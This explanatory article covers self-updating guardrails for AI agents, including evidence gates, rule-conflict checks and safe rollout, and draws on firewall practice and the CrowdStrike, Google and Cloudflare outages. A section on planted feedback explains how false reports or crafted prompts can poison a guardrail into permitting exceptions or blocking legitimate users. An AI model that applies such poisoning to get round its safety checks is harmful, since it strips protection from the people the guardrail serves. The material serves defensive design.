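| ReasoningBank | 93.6 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| LiSA | 96.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |

ReasoningBank did well with correct feedback but lost nearly 8 points when a fifth of the feedback was wrong, because one bad report could become a rule that affected many later decisions. Synapse lost less than 3 points, because a bad report affected only requests that resembled it. LiSA lost 4.5 points but still scored well above both.

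The gate mattered mainly when feedback was wrong. With correct feedback, removing it lowered LiSA's score by 0.3 points on average, while removing the local rules lowered it by 3.1. With 20% of the labels flipped, LiSA scored 85.4 without a gate, 88.3 with a gate based only on the share of correct cases, and 91.7 with the Beta gate.

The model that writes the rules mattered about as much as the quality of the feedback. When Kim and colleagues replaced that model with a much smaller one, the score with correct feedback fell from 96.2 to 91.5, slightly below LiSA's score with a fifth of the labels flipped. An operator who uses a smaller model to save money may lose most of the gate's benefit.

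The noise in these tests was milder than what a real company should expect. The team flipped labels independently and at random, while real users can make the same mistake because they share a misunderstanding. The simulation also collected reports only on decisions that the guardrail had got wrong, so a flipped label marked a wrong decision as correct. It included no complaints about correct decisions, such as an employee wrongly insisting that a consultancy is the audit firm. Every mistake also produced a report, even when a file went to the wrong person, which often goes unnoticed in an office.

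### What the gate cannot do

Requiring several reports before adding a rule delays protection against rare attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds once a month, people notice half of the successes, and the system needs five reports to add a rule. Collecting those reports would take about ten months, and ten attacks would succeed in that time. The requirement is therefore a poor way to handle rare, severe attacks, such as an attempt to export the whole customer database. A person who understands the first incident can write a rule without waiting for four more reports.

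The formula also assumes that past cases are representative of future ones. If the rule "audit firm: allow" has ten supporting cases and all of them concern the ledger, its confidence at the 10% quantile is 0.81, even though none of those cases tested the rule on the merger plan. A rule that is too broad can keep a perfect record if it is never tested on the cases it gets wrong.

The cases must also be independent. Ten reports from one email thread provide roughly as much evidence as one report. If ten reports came from two people who each complained five times about the same thing, it would be fairer to count them as two, and the confidence would fall from 0.81 to 0.46.

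LiSA's own counts don't meet this standard. When the stronger model writes new rules each evening, each rule starts with one supporting case for every report that day that called for the same decision, whatever the report was about. Suppose a day brings eight wrongful refusals and one wrongful permission. A new rule about auditors that allows requests would start with eight cases for it and one against, so it would pass the gate immediately, even if only one report mentioned an auditor. One rule that Kim and colleagues print has 170 supporting cases, although their longest simulations contained only 500 requests and the guardrail decided most of them correctly. That total is hard to reach unless some reports counted more than once.

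The gate still improved the scores, so even loose counting seems to help against random errors. But an operator who wants the confidence figure to have the meaning the formula gives it should count only reports that are relevant to the rule, and count each report once.

### Planted feedback

Some false reports are deliberate. A dishonest employee might report a correct refusal as a mistake to get an exception, and an outsider might cause the system to block other people's legitimate requests. This is a reliability problem as well as a security problem, because the guardrail can get worse even when every component works as designed.

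The second risk, which Slater names but didn't test, is that someone who knows how the framework works could write prompts that lead it to produce overly broad rules, which would then block ordinary users. The framework checks that each new rule has a valid format, but a validly formatted rule can still block half the company's customers. It also has no evidence gate, so a single blocked answer is enough to create a rule.

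LiSA is easier to manipulate through its local rules than through its broad ones. One false report can create a pair of local rules if it resembles a genuine report with the opposite decision. The judging model also receives the opposing rule and the counts, so it may still decide correctly, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this. False reports can also weaken good rules, since a single contradicting report is enough to push a broad rule with five or six supporting cases back below the threshold.

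Security researchers faced the same problem twenty years ago with computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. A filter can stop a worm by recognising its signature, a pattern that appears in all of its traffic. Worms spread faster than analysts could write signatures, so researchers built systems, such as Polygraph, that extracted signatures automatically from suspicious traffic.

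These systems depended on another program to pick out suspicious traffic, and it sometimes picked harmless traffic by mistake. *Misleading worm signature generators using deliberate noise injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that an attacker who added such errors on purpose could stop Polygraph from learning useful signatures. The survey *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) classes this as indirect poisoning, in which the attacker can't reach the training data but can influence the material it comes from. Someone who files a false complaint about a guardrail is in the same position.

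In the same year, *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed that an attacker could mislead the learning step with worm samples alone. The system mistakes incidental features in the samples for essential ones, and later copies of the worm leave those features out. The resulting signature is too narrow to catch these copies, like a guardrail rule that fits one attack's wording and misses the next attack.

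Venkataraman, Blum and Song then asked how far better learning methods could solve the problem in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (2008). According to the summary in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), they proved that an adversary can force a minimum number of mistakes on systems whose signatures require several yes-or-no features at once. AutoSpec's rules use very similar conditions, so a better search alone is unlikely to remove the problem.

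Newsome and colleagues point out that spam filters similarly learn from one pool of harmless samples and another of malicious ones. Spammers write everything in the malicious pool. If they fill their messages with ordinary business vocabulary, a filter trained on them may start to treat invoices and meeting requests as spam.

These cases are a reason for caution about LiSA's result with 20% of the labels flipped. Random errors are spread over many subjects and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker can aim every false report at one rule. Five planted reports might be less than 1% of a company's monthly total and still be all the evidence there is about a particular recipient.

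### Defences and what they cost

An operator can start by recording which reports led to each rule, who sent them and when. If an employee's account turns out to be compromised, the operator can then find and withdraw every rule that depended on it. This works only if the record is precise. LiSA stores the reports behind each broad rule, but it lists the whole day's batch, so a rule about auditors may also point to a complaint about a medical record. Keeping these records also raises privacy concerns, because the reports can contain confidential material and people may complain less if they know that the system keeps their names.

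Limiting how much each source can contribute makes it harder to plant feedback. If each person counts once per rule, a gate that requires five supporting cases requires five people. That is an obstacle inside a company, where accounts belong to known employees, but a weak one for a public chatbot, where anyone can open more accounts. The limit can also hold back good rules on specialised subjects. If only two people in finance deal with the auditors, rule B will never get five supporters, however often the agent refuses their requests.

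Independent confirmation avoids that difficulty by checking the claim against something the reporter doesn't control. For rule B, the company's register of contracts would show whether the firm is its auditor. Asking a second language model to read the same complaint gives much less protection, because both models depend on the same possibly false story. At five minutes each, though, confirming 200 reports a week would take a person almost 17 hours, so an operator may want to confirm only reports that would change a rule.

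The last defence is to require a person's approval before a rule loosens the guardrail. LiSA has a weaker version, which sets separate confidence thresholds for rules that allow and rules that refuse. Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this works, because most rules that survived in their simulations soon had so much evidence that changing the thresholds made little difference. A human reviewer can consider whether the exception makes sense at all, which can't be determined by counting cases. However, employees with legitimate needs have to wait for approval.

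Requiring approval for permissive rules also doesn't prevent the attack Slater describes, in which the planted rule blocks too much. Reviewing blocking rules as well would slow every urgent fix. A faster safeguard is to test each new blocking rule on the harmless cases in the reference set before it takes effect, and hold it back if it blocks more than a few of them.

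## Checking a new rule against the rules already in force

A new rule can be based on good evidence and still cause harm if it conflicts with a rule the guardrail already enforces. For example, one rule might block sending confidential files to outsiders, while another allows sending files to the audit firm for the annual audit. Each rule looks sensible on its own, but they conflict when the audit requires a confidential file.

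### Conflict and regression

In their work on VEPA, Nguyen and colleagues give exact definitions of conflict and regression. An event is one action by an agent, with details such as the file and the recipient. The scope of a rule is the set of all events that meet its condition. Two rules *r* and *r′* conflict when

decision(*r*) ≠ decision(*r′*) and scope(*r*) ∩ scope(*r′*) ≠ ∅

Two rules conflict if their decisions differ and at least one possible event falls within both scopes. Such an event is called a witness. For A and B, sending the ledger to the audit firm is a witness. The event only has to be possible, so software can find a conflict before it affects anyone.

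Regression depends on labelled examples. Let *C* be the stored events that the old version decided correctly, each paired with its correct decision *y*. The new version regresses on an event *e* in *C* when

new decision(*e*) ≠ *y*

A rule set can also make no decision because no rule applies. If the old version correctly refused an event and no rule in the new version covers it, that is a regression too.

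A rule set without conflicts can still regress. Deleting rule A creates no conflict, but the guardrail then stops refusing to email the customer database to a private address. Slater's framework regressed without any conflict between its learned rules. None of them can allow anything, so no two can conflict in this sense, but they blocked some harmless prompts that the filter had let through when its rule store was empty.

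VEPA also gets some cases wrong that it used to get right, even though every version of its rule set passes a conflict check. Nguyen and colleagues took the cases that all the systems in their comparison had decided correctly before learning anything, and measured what share each system later got wrong. VEPA got 3.8% wrong, compared with 7.5% for AGrail and 8.5% for LiSA, which both keep their rules as prose.

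### When rules A and B collide

The loop drafted rule B as "audit firm, for the annual audit: allow". The table shows how two simple ways of settling the conflict handle four emails to the audit firm.

| File and stated purpose | If refusals always win | If the newest rule wins | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger, for the audit | refuse | allow | allow |
| Customer database, for the audit | refuse | allow | refuse |
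| Merger plan, for advice on the deal | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Published accounts, for the audit | allow | allow | allow |

If refusals always take precedence, rule B has no effect on confidential files. It applies only to files like the published accounts, which the agent could already send. The employee in finance still can't send the ledger, so she will probably complain again, and the loop may write another rule that also has no effect.

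If the newest rule takes precedence, the system allows the ledger to be sent, but it also allows the customer database to be sent whenever someone gives the audit as the reason. The result also depends on dates that have nothing to do with safety. If an engineer rewrites rule A next month to correct a spelling mistake, A becomes the newest rule and the ledger is blocked again.

The third option is to split rule A into two narrower rules:

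- A1: confidential file, outside recipient other than the audit firm: refuse
- A2: confidential file, audit firm, any purpose other than the annual audit: refuse

No event now falls under both a refusing rule and rule B, so the conflict is gone. But the guardrail still releases the customer database, as it did when the newest rule took precedence. To stop that, the company has to limit B to certain files, such as accounting records, and add a rule that refuses the audit firm any other confidential file. Software can find the overlap between A and B, but somebody has to decide whether the payroll counts as an accounting record, based on what the auditors need.

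### Why a precedence order hides conflicts

Most rule systems fix in advance which rule wins when two conflict. XACML, a widely known language for access-control policies, offers several ways to do this. *XACML v4.0*, a 2024 draft from OASIS, which maintains the language, describes three. Under deny-overrides, one refusal outweighs any number of permissions. Permit-overrides does the reverse, and first-applicable uses the first rule in the list that applies.

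These methods are useful because the software has to do something with every request, and an email can't wait for two departments to settle a disagreement. But nobody learns that the rules conflicted. The previous version of XACML also had a method that returned an error if more than one policy applied to a request, which would at least have exposed the overlap, but OASIS removed it from the new draft.

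A fixed order can also override strong evidence. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sends each question to a suitable AI model. A question about quantum tunnelling scores 0.52 as mathematics and 0.89 as science. Both scores pass the threshold of 0.5, but the mathematics rule has higher priority, so the question goes to the mathematics model and the person who wrote the rules gets no warning. A guardrail with the same design could allow a message that faintly resembles a permitted request but strongly resembles an attack.

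When the rules are written in prose, the judging model may apply its own order of priority. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles of equal authority, such as buyer and seller. Asked directly, the models recognised the conflict 72% of the time. When they answered ordinary questions in those roles, they mentioned it only 22% of the time, and 45% of their answers simply followed one role. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports something similar for a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which acknowledged a conflict in 32% of its responses when the instructions contained one or two conflicts, and in 64% when they contained five or six. Neither experiment involved a guardrail, but a judging model that reads both A and B is in much the same position, and its log may contain only "allow", with no record of the conflict.

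Liu and colleagues suggest writing the rules as a decision tree instead, though they had not yet built this part. Whoever writes the rules must include a branch for each overlap and a final branch for everything else, and the program won't run if one is missing. For the office agent, one branch would be "confidential, audit firm, annual audit". The writer could still make a bad choice for that branch, but would have to make it explicitly rather than let the order of a list decide.

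### Lessons from firewalls

Network administrators have had this problem for decades. A firewall compares each packet of network traffic with an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) classifies the ways two rules in such a list can interfere with each other. Four of these apply directly to the office agent.

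- Shadowing: an earlier rule covers everything that a later rule covers and gives the opposite decision, so the later rule never takes effect. If B applied only to confidential files and stood below A, A would shadow it.
- Generalisation: a later rule covers everything that an earlier rule covers, and more, with the opposite decision. Moving that narrower B above A would make A a generalisation of it. People often write exceptions this way on purpose.
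- Correlation: each rule covers some of the other's cases but not all, and the decisions differ. A and B as written are correlated, because A also covers other outsiders and B also covers files that aren't confidential.
- Redundancy: removing a rule changes no decision, because another rule already gives the same one. "Confidential file, competitor: refuse" would add nothing to A.

VEPA's definition of conflict includes shadowing, generalisation and correlation. VEPA is therefore stricter than a firewall. It forbids even a deliberate exception unless the rule's author also excludes that case from the broader rule. This makes the rules longer and more numerous, but their order no longer matters.

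Al-Shaer and colleagues recommend placing a new rule above any broader rule and below any narrower one. This works for exceptions but can't settle a correlation. Here, the ledger and the customer database both match rules A and B, so either order would allow both files or refuse both.

Experienced people make these mistakes too. Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 administrators to turn a written security policy into rules for a single firewall, and the administrators wrote about 40 rules on average. Anomalies amounted to about 8% of the experts' rules and 27% of the beginners' rules. Hu and Ahn (2012) cite another set of firewall policies that contained anomalies even though nine experts had helped maintain them.

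But many overlaps are harmless, and a tool that reported all of them would be tiresome to use. In *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) examined 11,088 lists of access rules on a university network and found conflicting overlaps in 37.7%. The share fell to about 18.6% when they left out pairs in which one rule lay entirely inside the other, as an ordinary exception does.

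*Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components* (2019) presents algorithms that automatically rewrite a firewall's ordered rules into an equivalent list with no shadowing or redundancy. But an equivalent list makes the same decisions as the old one, so if A was wrongly blocking the ledger, the new list will still block it.

Al-Shaer and colleagues deliberately built their tool to warn the administrator and leave the correction to a person. Clarify, a prototype by Mondal and colleagues, goes further and has the user answer questions about where the new rule belongs. It is designed to find the old rules that overlap with the new one, pick the middle one, and show the user an example whose outcome depends on whether the new rule goes above or below it. Each answer rules out half of the remaining positions, so eight questions would be enough even if the new rule overlapped with 240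 old ones. The prototype itself only compares the top of the list with the bottom.

The same kind of question would help with rule B. The head of finance can answer "The agent is about to send the customer database to the audit firm for the annual audit. Should it?" much more easily than she can decide whether B should outrank A. If she says no to the database and yes to the ledger, no ordering of A and B gives both answers, and someone must rewrite the rules.

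### Checking thousands of pairs

A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 240 rules that Slater's framework generated in a typical trial make 28,680 pairs. A person checking one pair per minute would need 478 hours, or about twelve working weeks. Adding one more rule requires only 240 new comparisons, but those would still take four hours, which is far too slow for a system that updates within minutes.

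Software can easily check a new rule against existing ones if the rules are typed, meaning each condition names a field and the values it accepts from a fixed list. Two rules overlap if they accept at least one common value for every field.

| Field | Values A accepts | Values B accepts | Values both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | confidential | any | confidential |
| Recipient | audit firm, other outsider | audit firm | audit firm |
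| Purpose | any | annual audit | annual audit |

Every cell in the last column has a value, so A and B overlap, and those values together form a witness, a case that both rules cover. If A1, which leaves out the audit firm, replaces A, the recipient row has no shared value and the conflict disappears. Checks of this kind have long been fast. The tool that Al-Shaer and colleagues wrote took at most about 240 milliseconds to analyse 90 firewall rules on a computer with a 400 MHz processor.

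Similarity rules, like those in Slater's framework, are harder to check. Liu and colleagues treat each stored example as a point on a sphere and its rule as a circular cap around that point. Two caps overlap if the angle between their centres is less than the sum of their radii. With a similarity threshold of 0.8, each radius is arccos(0.8), or about 37 degrees, so two rules overlap whenever their examples are less than about 74 degrees apart. That corresponds to a similarity of only 0.28. Many pairs of rules will therefore overlap, even if no real message ever falls in the shared region.

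Liu and colleagues argue that when a condition depends on a trained classifier, nobody can rule out a conflict without knowing which messages will arrive. They recommend running test messages with known correct results and rescaling similarity scores so that only the strongest match counts. Rescaling suits software that must choose one model for each question. It suits a guardrail less well, because a message can be mostly about an audit and still contain an attack.

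Rules in free prose are the hardest to check. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find contradictions in the privacy policies of ten popular apps. The models found substantially more contradictions than an older specialised tool, whose five reports were all false. Two of the researchers checked the reports by hand and agreed on about 90% of them, so even people can differ over what counts as a contradiction. The researchers had no complete list of the contradictions, so they couldn't tell how many the models missed. An operator with prose rules can use a model's warnings as leads, but shouldn't conclude that the rules agree because the model found no contradictions.

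### How VEPA admits a rule

VEPA writes its rules in a typed format so that a program can check them, and uses language models only to describe events and suggest changes. A small model turns each action into a typed event with eight parts: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. The model must choose values from a fixed vocabulary and write "unknown" where evidence is missing.

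"Unknown" counts as an ordinary value, which can be dangerous. A rule that allows any file whose sensitivity is not "confidential" will also allow one whose sensitivity is "unknown", unless the rule excludes that value too. Nguyen and colleagues warn the rule-writing model about this.

After each round of feedback, VEPA sorts the stored events into those that the current rules decided correctly and those that they got wrong or left undecided. A stronger model reads examples of both and proposes a patch, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.

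An ordinary program, the verifier, then rejects any patch that uses a field or value outside the vocabulary or would leave two overlapping rules with opposite decisions. It sends the witness back to the model so the model can avoid the same mistake in its next attempt. The check covers every event the fields can describe, including events that have never occurred.

#### Trading repair against regression

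VEPA tries up to 30 patches in each update. Every patched version that passes the verifier gets a repair score, which is its F1 on past failures, and a preservation score, which is its F1 on the cases that the old rules decided correctly. VEPA sets aside any version that another beats on one score and at least matches on the other. It builds further patches on the remaining versions, favouring those whose decisions differ most from the others' to avoid repeatedly refining near-copies.

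At the end, VEPA takes the lower of each version's repair and preservation scores and chooses the version for which that score is highest. Suppose version A scores 0.9 for repair and 0.7 for preservation, B scores 0.8 and 0.9, and C scores 0.6 and 1.0. Their lower scores are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, so VEPA picks B, although C would have broken nothing.

This method can accept many regressions for a few extra repairs when the store holds many more successes than failures. Suppose there are 50 failures and 5,000 correct decisions, and the two scores are simply the share of failures repaired and the share of correct decisions preserved. One patch repairs 40 failures and breaks 500 correct decisions, so it scores 0.8 and 0.9. Another repairs 35 and breaks none, so it scores 0.7 and 1.0. VEPA would choose the first, which repairs five more failures but causes 500 more regressions. The measured regression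 rate of 3.8% suggests that results are usually much better. Still, an operator would be wise to cap regressions before the final choice, as Sangfor does with its 5-point limit, and to allow none on the most serious cases.

#### Activation by evidence

A rule that passes the verifier isn't used for decisions until it also passes a version of LiSA's evidence gate. At the default settings, a rule needs 13 supporting cases if none contradict it, and about 32 if one does. That is more than LiSA requires, but Nguyen and colleagues chose a lenient measure of confidence so that the rule set would grow quickly. A rule that only just passes has nearly an even chance of being wrong in more than 5% of its cases.

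VEPA counts its evidence more carefully than LiSA. It runs each rule on the stored events and counts only those within the rule's scope, so a complaint about a medical record can't support a rule about auditors. But the count can include the cases the model used to write the rule. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the evidence look better than it is, and suggest that operators who can wait count only later cases.

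The gate could also leave a gap in protection after a careful split. VEPA starts a new count for each new or altered rule, using the stored events within that rule's scope. Rule A may have hundreds of supporting cases, but if only two of them involve the audit firm, A2 starts with two and stays inactive. A has already been removed, so no active rule blocks sending the merger plan to the audit firm. The search wouldn't detect the gap, because it scores all the verified rules together, including the inactive ones. Nguyen and colleagues don't report whether this happened in their tests. An operator could prevent it by keeping A in force, and B on hold, until every replacement for A has passed the gate.

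### How well it works

Nguyen and colleagues replayed recorded agent actions from three safety and security benchmarks, mixed into one stream. In each round, every system decided whether to allow or refuse each action in a new batch, then received the correct decisions for half of them. The scores are the average of the F1 for allowing and the F1 for refusing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feedback | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
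|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10% of labels flipped at random | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 10% corrupted, only on prompt injections | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The first two rows count only events for which VEPA had an active rule. The other systems faced the same events, but VEPA could in effect skip any event its rules didn't cover. When Nguyen and colleagues ran each benchmark separately, VEPA's rules covered between 80% and 89% of new events by the end. In another test, a language model decided the uncovered events, and VEPA still outperformed the other systems on the whole stream. With feedback labels for only 5% of events, VEPA scored 0.79, compared with 0.74 for LiSA.

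Some of the advantage probably comes from the typed events. RIPPER, a rule-learning program from 1995, scored 0.79, about the same as LiSA, when it learned from the same typed events with correct feedback. But it got 12.7% of previously correct cases wrong, more than three times VEPA's rate.

When a tenth of the labels were wrong, VEPA still had the highest score, but its score also fell the most, by 0.05 compared with 0.04 for LiSA and 0.01 for AGrail. So Nguyen and colleagues are only partly right to describe it as more robust to noisy feedback.

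The test with corrupted prompt-injection labels comes closer to a deliberate attack. The best of the other systems, apparently one of the older rule learners, scored 0.81, so VEPA's lead was small. The score covers all kinds of events, so it doesn't show how many more prompt injections got through. An attacker could get the guardrail to allow one particular trick while the average stayed high.

The team removed parts of VEPA one at a time to see which ones matter. F1 fell by 0.13 without the verifier, by 0.04 when a simpler search kept only the latest candidate, and by 0.03 without the evidence gate. These scores cover the whole stream, with no help from a language model and every undecided event counted as an error. The verifier clearly helps, but catching conflicts may not account for all of the 0.13, because the verifier also rejects rules that refer to fields or values that don't exist.

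### Where the guarantee stops

VEPA guarantees that its active rules never contradict each other and that the same typed event always gets the same decision under the same rules. These guarantees apply only after the small model has described the event. If an email calls the customer database a public price list and the model uses that description, it will set the sensitivity field to "public". Rule A then won't apply, and the database will leave the company even though the rules are consistent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest filling more of the fields from trusted records. For the office agent, this could mean taking the sensitivity from the company's own file labels instead of from the email.

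The fixed vocabulary also limits what the rules can express, as the list of conditions does in AutoSpec. If no field records what kind of file it is, no patch can distinguish the ledger from the customer database. VEPA then has the proposing model return the best patch it can and explain what the fields can't express. Each rule also applies to only one event at a time, so the rules can't catch two emails that are harmless separately but reveal the merger together.

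Events that no active rule covers go to a fallback, which in the tests was a language model that received the rules as reference material. The fallback can't overrule an active rule, but its own decisions carry no guarantee. A new installation starts with no rules, so at first the fallback decides everything. Later, it still gets the events least like past ones, and those are likely to include new attacks.

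VEPA protects less well against regression than against conflict, because it checks for regressions only among stored examples. Suppose nobody has ever tried to send a merger plan to the audit firm. The model could then propose the careless rule "audit firm: allow" and narrow A to accommodate it. The verifier would find no conflict, and the search would find no regression as long as the company wanted to allow every stored email to the firm.

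An operator could close much of this gap by comparing the old and new rules directly, much as Clarify does for network rules. Software can find the combinations of field values that the two versions decide differently, without labelled examples. The list might be long, so the software should group similar cases and put newly allowed ones first. A reviewer who saw that the new rules allow sending a merger plan to an audit firm, which the old rules refused, would probably stop the update.

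## Releasing an update without breaking the system

A rule can pass every check on its meaning and still crash the software that enforces it. Suppose each of the office agent's rules has fields for sensitivity, recipient and purpose. Rule A and every other rule the company has used so far set the purpose to "any". Rule B is the first to name a purpose, "annual audit". If the programmers forgot to pass the purpose to the rule checker, nobody will have noticed, because no rule has needed it. When version 2 arrives, the checker looks for a purpose, finds nothing and crashes, which stops the agent from sending anything, including harmless documents like the canteen menu.

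Almost exactly this happened to CrowdStrike in 2024, and Google and Cloudflare had similar outages in 2025. In each case, people or ordinary automated pipelines made the changes, and no AI system wrote the rules. The outages are still relevant because a bad file can crash enforcement software, whoever or whatever produced it.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, which watches computers for signs of attack. Its sensor, the part installed on each computer, runs partly inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error stops the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new sensor code in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It delivered detection rules separately, in files that the sensor downloaded while running, and did not release these files in stages. CrowdStrike's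 *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) stresses that the files contain configuration data, not code.

In February 2024, a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule for attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the mismatch went unnoticed for nearly five months. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The first four rules CrowdStrike released, in March and April, didn't use the field either.

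On 19 July at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator had checked the file against the definition, which also listed 21 fields, and passed it. But the sensor on each computer had a list of only 20 items. When it tried to read the 21st, it took whatever was in memory just past the end of the list and used it as an address. Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read from that address.

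CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected computers that hadn't yet connected, but restoring the ones that had crashed took much longer. By 29 July, ten days later, the number of the company's Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update.

CrowdStrike says it released the rules because it trusted the March test, the validator and the record of the earlier rules. That record was weak evidence, since none of the earlier rules had used the broken part. An evidence gate can likewise approve a faulty update if its evidence comes from cases that never used the faulty part.

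### Google Cloud, June 2025

The Google outage began in Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Because it checks policies, it is closer to a guardrail. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's incident report. On 29 May 2025, Google added code for a new kind of quota check. Engineers released the code region by region, but it would run only when a policy called for it. No policy did during that time, so the staged release finished without testing the code.

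At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads. In a preliminary report, Google (2025) described it as an invalid automated quota update. The database copied the change worldwide within seconds. In every region, the new code crashed when it tried to use a missing value, and it crashed again after each restart.

Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. The new code included a "red button", a switch that turned off that check, and within 40 minutes they had applied it everywhere. Smaller regions recovered first. In the larger ones, the restarting copies of Service Control all tried to read their policies from the database at once and overloaded it, so recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. The usual remedy is to make each copy wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure, but Service Control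 didn't do this. The last affected product recovered at 18:18, almost seven and a half hours after the outage began, according to the updates collected in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025).

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between visitors and a large share of the world's websites, and blocks attacks on the way. Its bot detection uses a machine learning model to score each request by how likely it is that a person, rather than a program, sent it. Website owners can block requests with low scores. The model reads a file of features, the traits of a request that it uses to predict the sender. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new copy to its whole network so the model could keep up with new bots.

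On 18 November, engineers changed database permissions to improve security. The query didn't specify a database, so after the change it also returned entries from a second one (Cloudflare, 2025). The number of features rose from about 60 to more than 200, but the proxy, the program that routes traffic, had reserved memory for only 200.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one, and the two failed differently. The new proxy crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also blocked people. Websites on the old proxy that didn't use bot scores were unaffected.

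Cloudflare was rolling out the permission change to its database machines gradually. Machines with the change produced a bad file and machines without it produced a good one, so the network failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and then failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time. The gradual rollout made the fault harder to recognise because it applied to the database change but not to the file that depended on it.

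| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows the first errors (Cloudflare's text gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers bypass the new proxy for two services that depend on it, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the bot file is the trigger and work on restoring an earlier copy |
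| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and find that the old copy works |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

Cloudflare took about two hours to find the cause and another 53 minutes to get a good file to every machine. So many people then tried to log in to its control panel at once that the panel slowed down again until about 15:30.

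### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Its firewall could inspect up to 128 kilobytes of each request, and engineers were gradually raising that limit to one megabyte. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, and they didn't need it at that point, so they turned it off. They did this through a separate system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

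The tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. Cloudflare (2025) says it had used its off-switch many times, but never on this kind of rule. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but other code had a years-old bug that made it fail when the rule's results were missing.

Every website that used both the old proxy and Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules began returning errors at 08:47. Those websites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Automated alerts came within three minutes, and engineers had reversed the change everywhere by 09:12, 25 minutes after the errors began. Cloudflare believes the safeguards it promised after its November outage would have helped prevent this one, but it hadn't finished installing them.

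A safer programming language prevents some of these failures but not all of them. Only the old proxy failed this time, because the new one is written in Rust, a language whose strict checks prevent this kind of mistake. But the November crash happened in the Rust proxy, because its code stopped the program when it couldn't load the file.

### How far the comparison with AI guardrails goes

The closest case to an AI guardrail failure is a shorter outage at Google. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to the safety filter behind all Gemini models made the filter lose capacity when it received certain requests. Google Cloud (2026) reports that customers in US regions and on the global service got overload errors for 1 hour 58 minutes, until engineers restored the earlier configuration. The models themselves hadn't broken, but the filter couldn't keep up. Nothing in the report suggests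 that an AI system made the change.

Automatic rule writing could make crashes like CrowdStrike's more likely because it produces more rules. CrowdStrike had released six rules of the new type when its customers' computers crashed, while Slater's framework wrote about 240 rules in a typical trial. If each new rule had a one in 1,000 chance of triggering an undiscovered fault, six rules would have a 0.6% chance of triggering at least one, and 240 would have a 21% chance (1 − 0.999^240). A language model may also combine fields in ways that no engineer thought to test.

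In other respects, a faulty guardrail update is less dangerous than the outages suggest. Most guardrails run as ordinary programs outside the kernel, so a crash would stop the agent but not the computer, and someone could restart the guardrail fairly easily. A rule that is a sentence in a judging model's memory can't make a program read past the end of a list, but it could still cause other problems, such as leading the model to answer in a format that the surrounding software can't read.

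### Checking the file before release

Web programmers check anything a visitor types into a form before using it, because it may be malformed or malicious. Companies often trust their own files more. After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as user input. That is a good standard for machine-written rules too, especially since part of their content may come from an attacker's prompt.

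A program should first run simple checks and reject the file if a required field is blank, a value has the wrong type, or the file exceeds a limit in the enforcement software. It should also hold back any file that differs greatly from the previous one. A jump from 60 features to over 200 would have looked suspicious even to an engineer who didn't know about the limit.

These checks need to use the limits of the running software. CrowdStrike's validator used a separate definition file that did not match the sensor. The program that builds the sensor now compares the number of inputs the file defines with the number the sensor supplies. The sensor also now checks the length of the input list before reading from it, which would prevent the crash even if every earlier check failed.

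The next step is to load the file into the real enforcement engine on a test machine. CrowdStrike had tested one rule of the new type in a realistic environment, but it didn't test each later rule there before release. It now does. For rule B, the test should include an email for the annual audit, one for another purpose and one with no purpose given. The test should also cover every version of the engine still in use, because Cloudflare's two proxies behaved differently in both outages.

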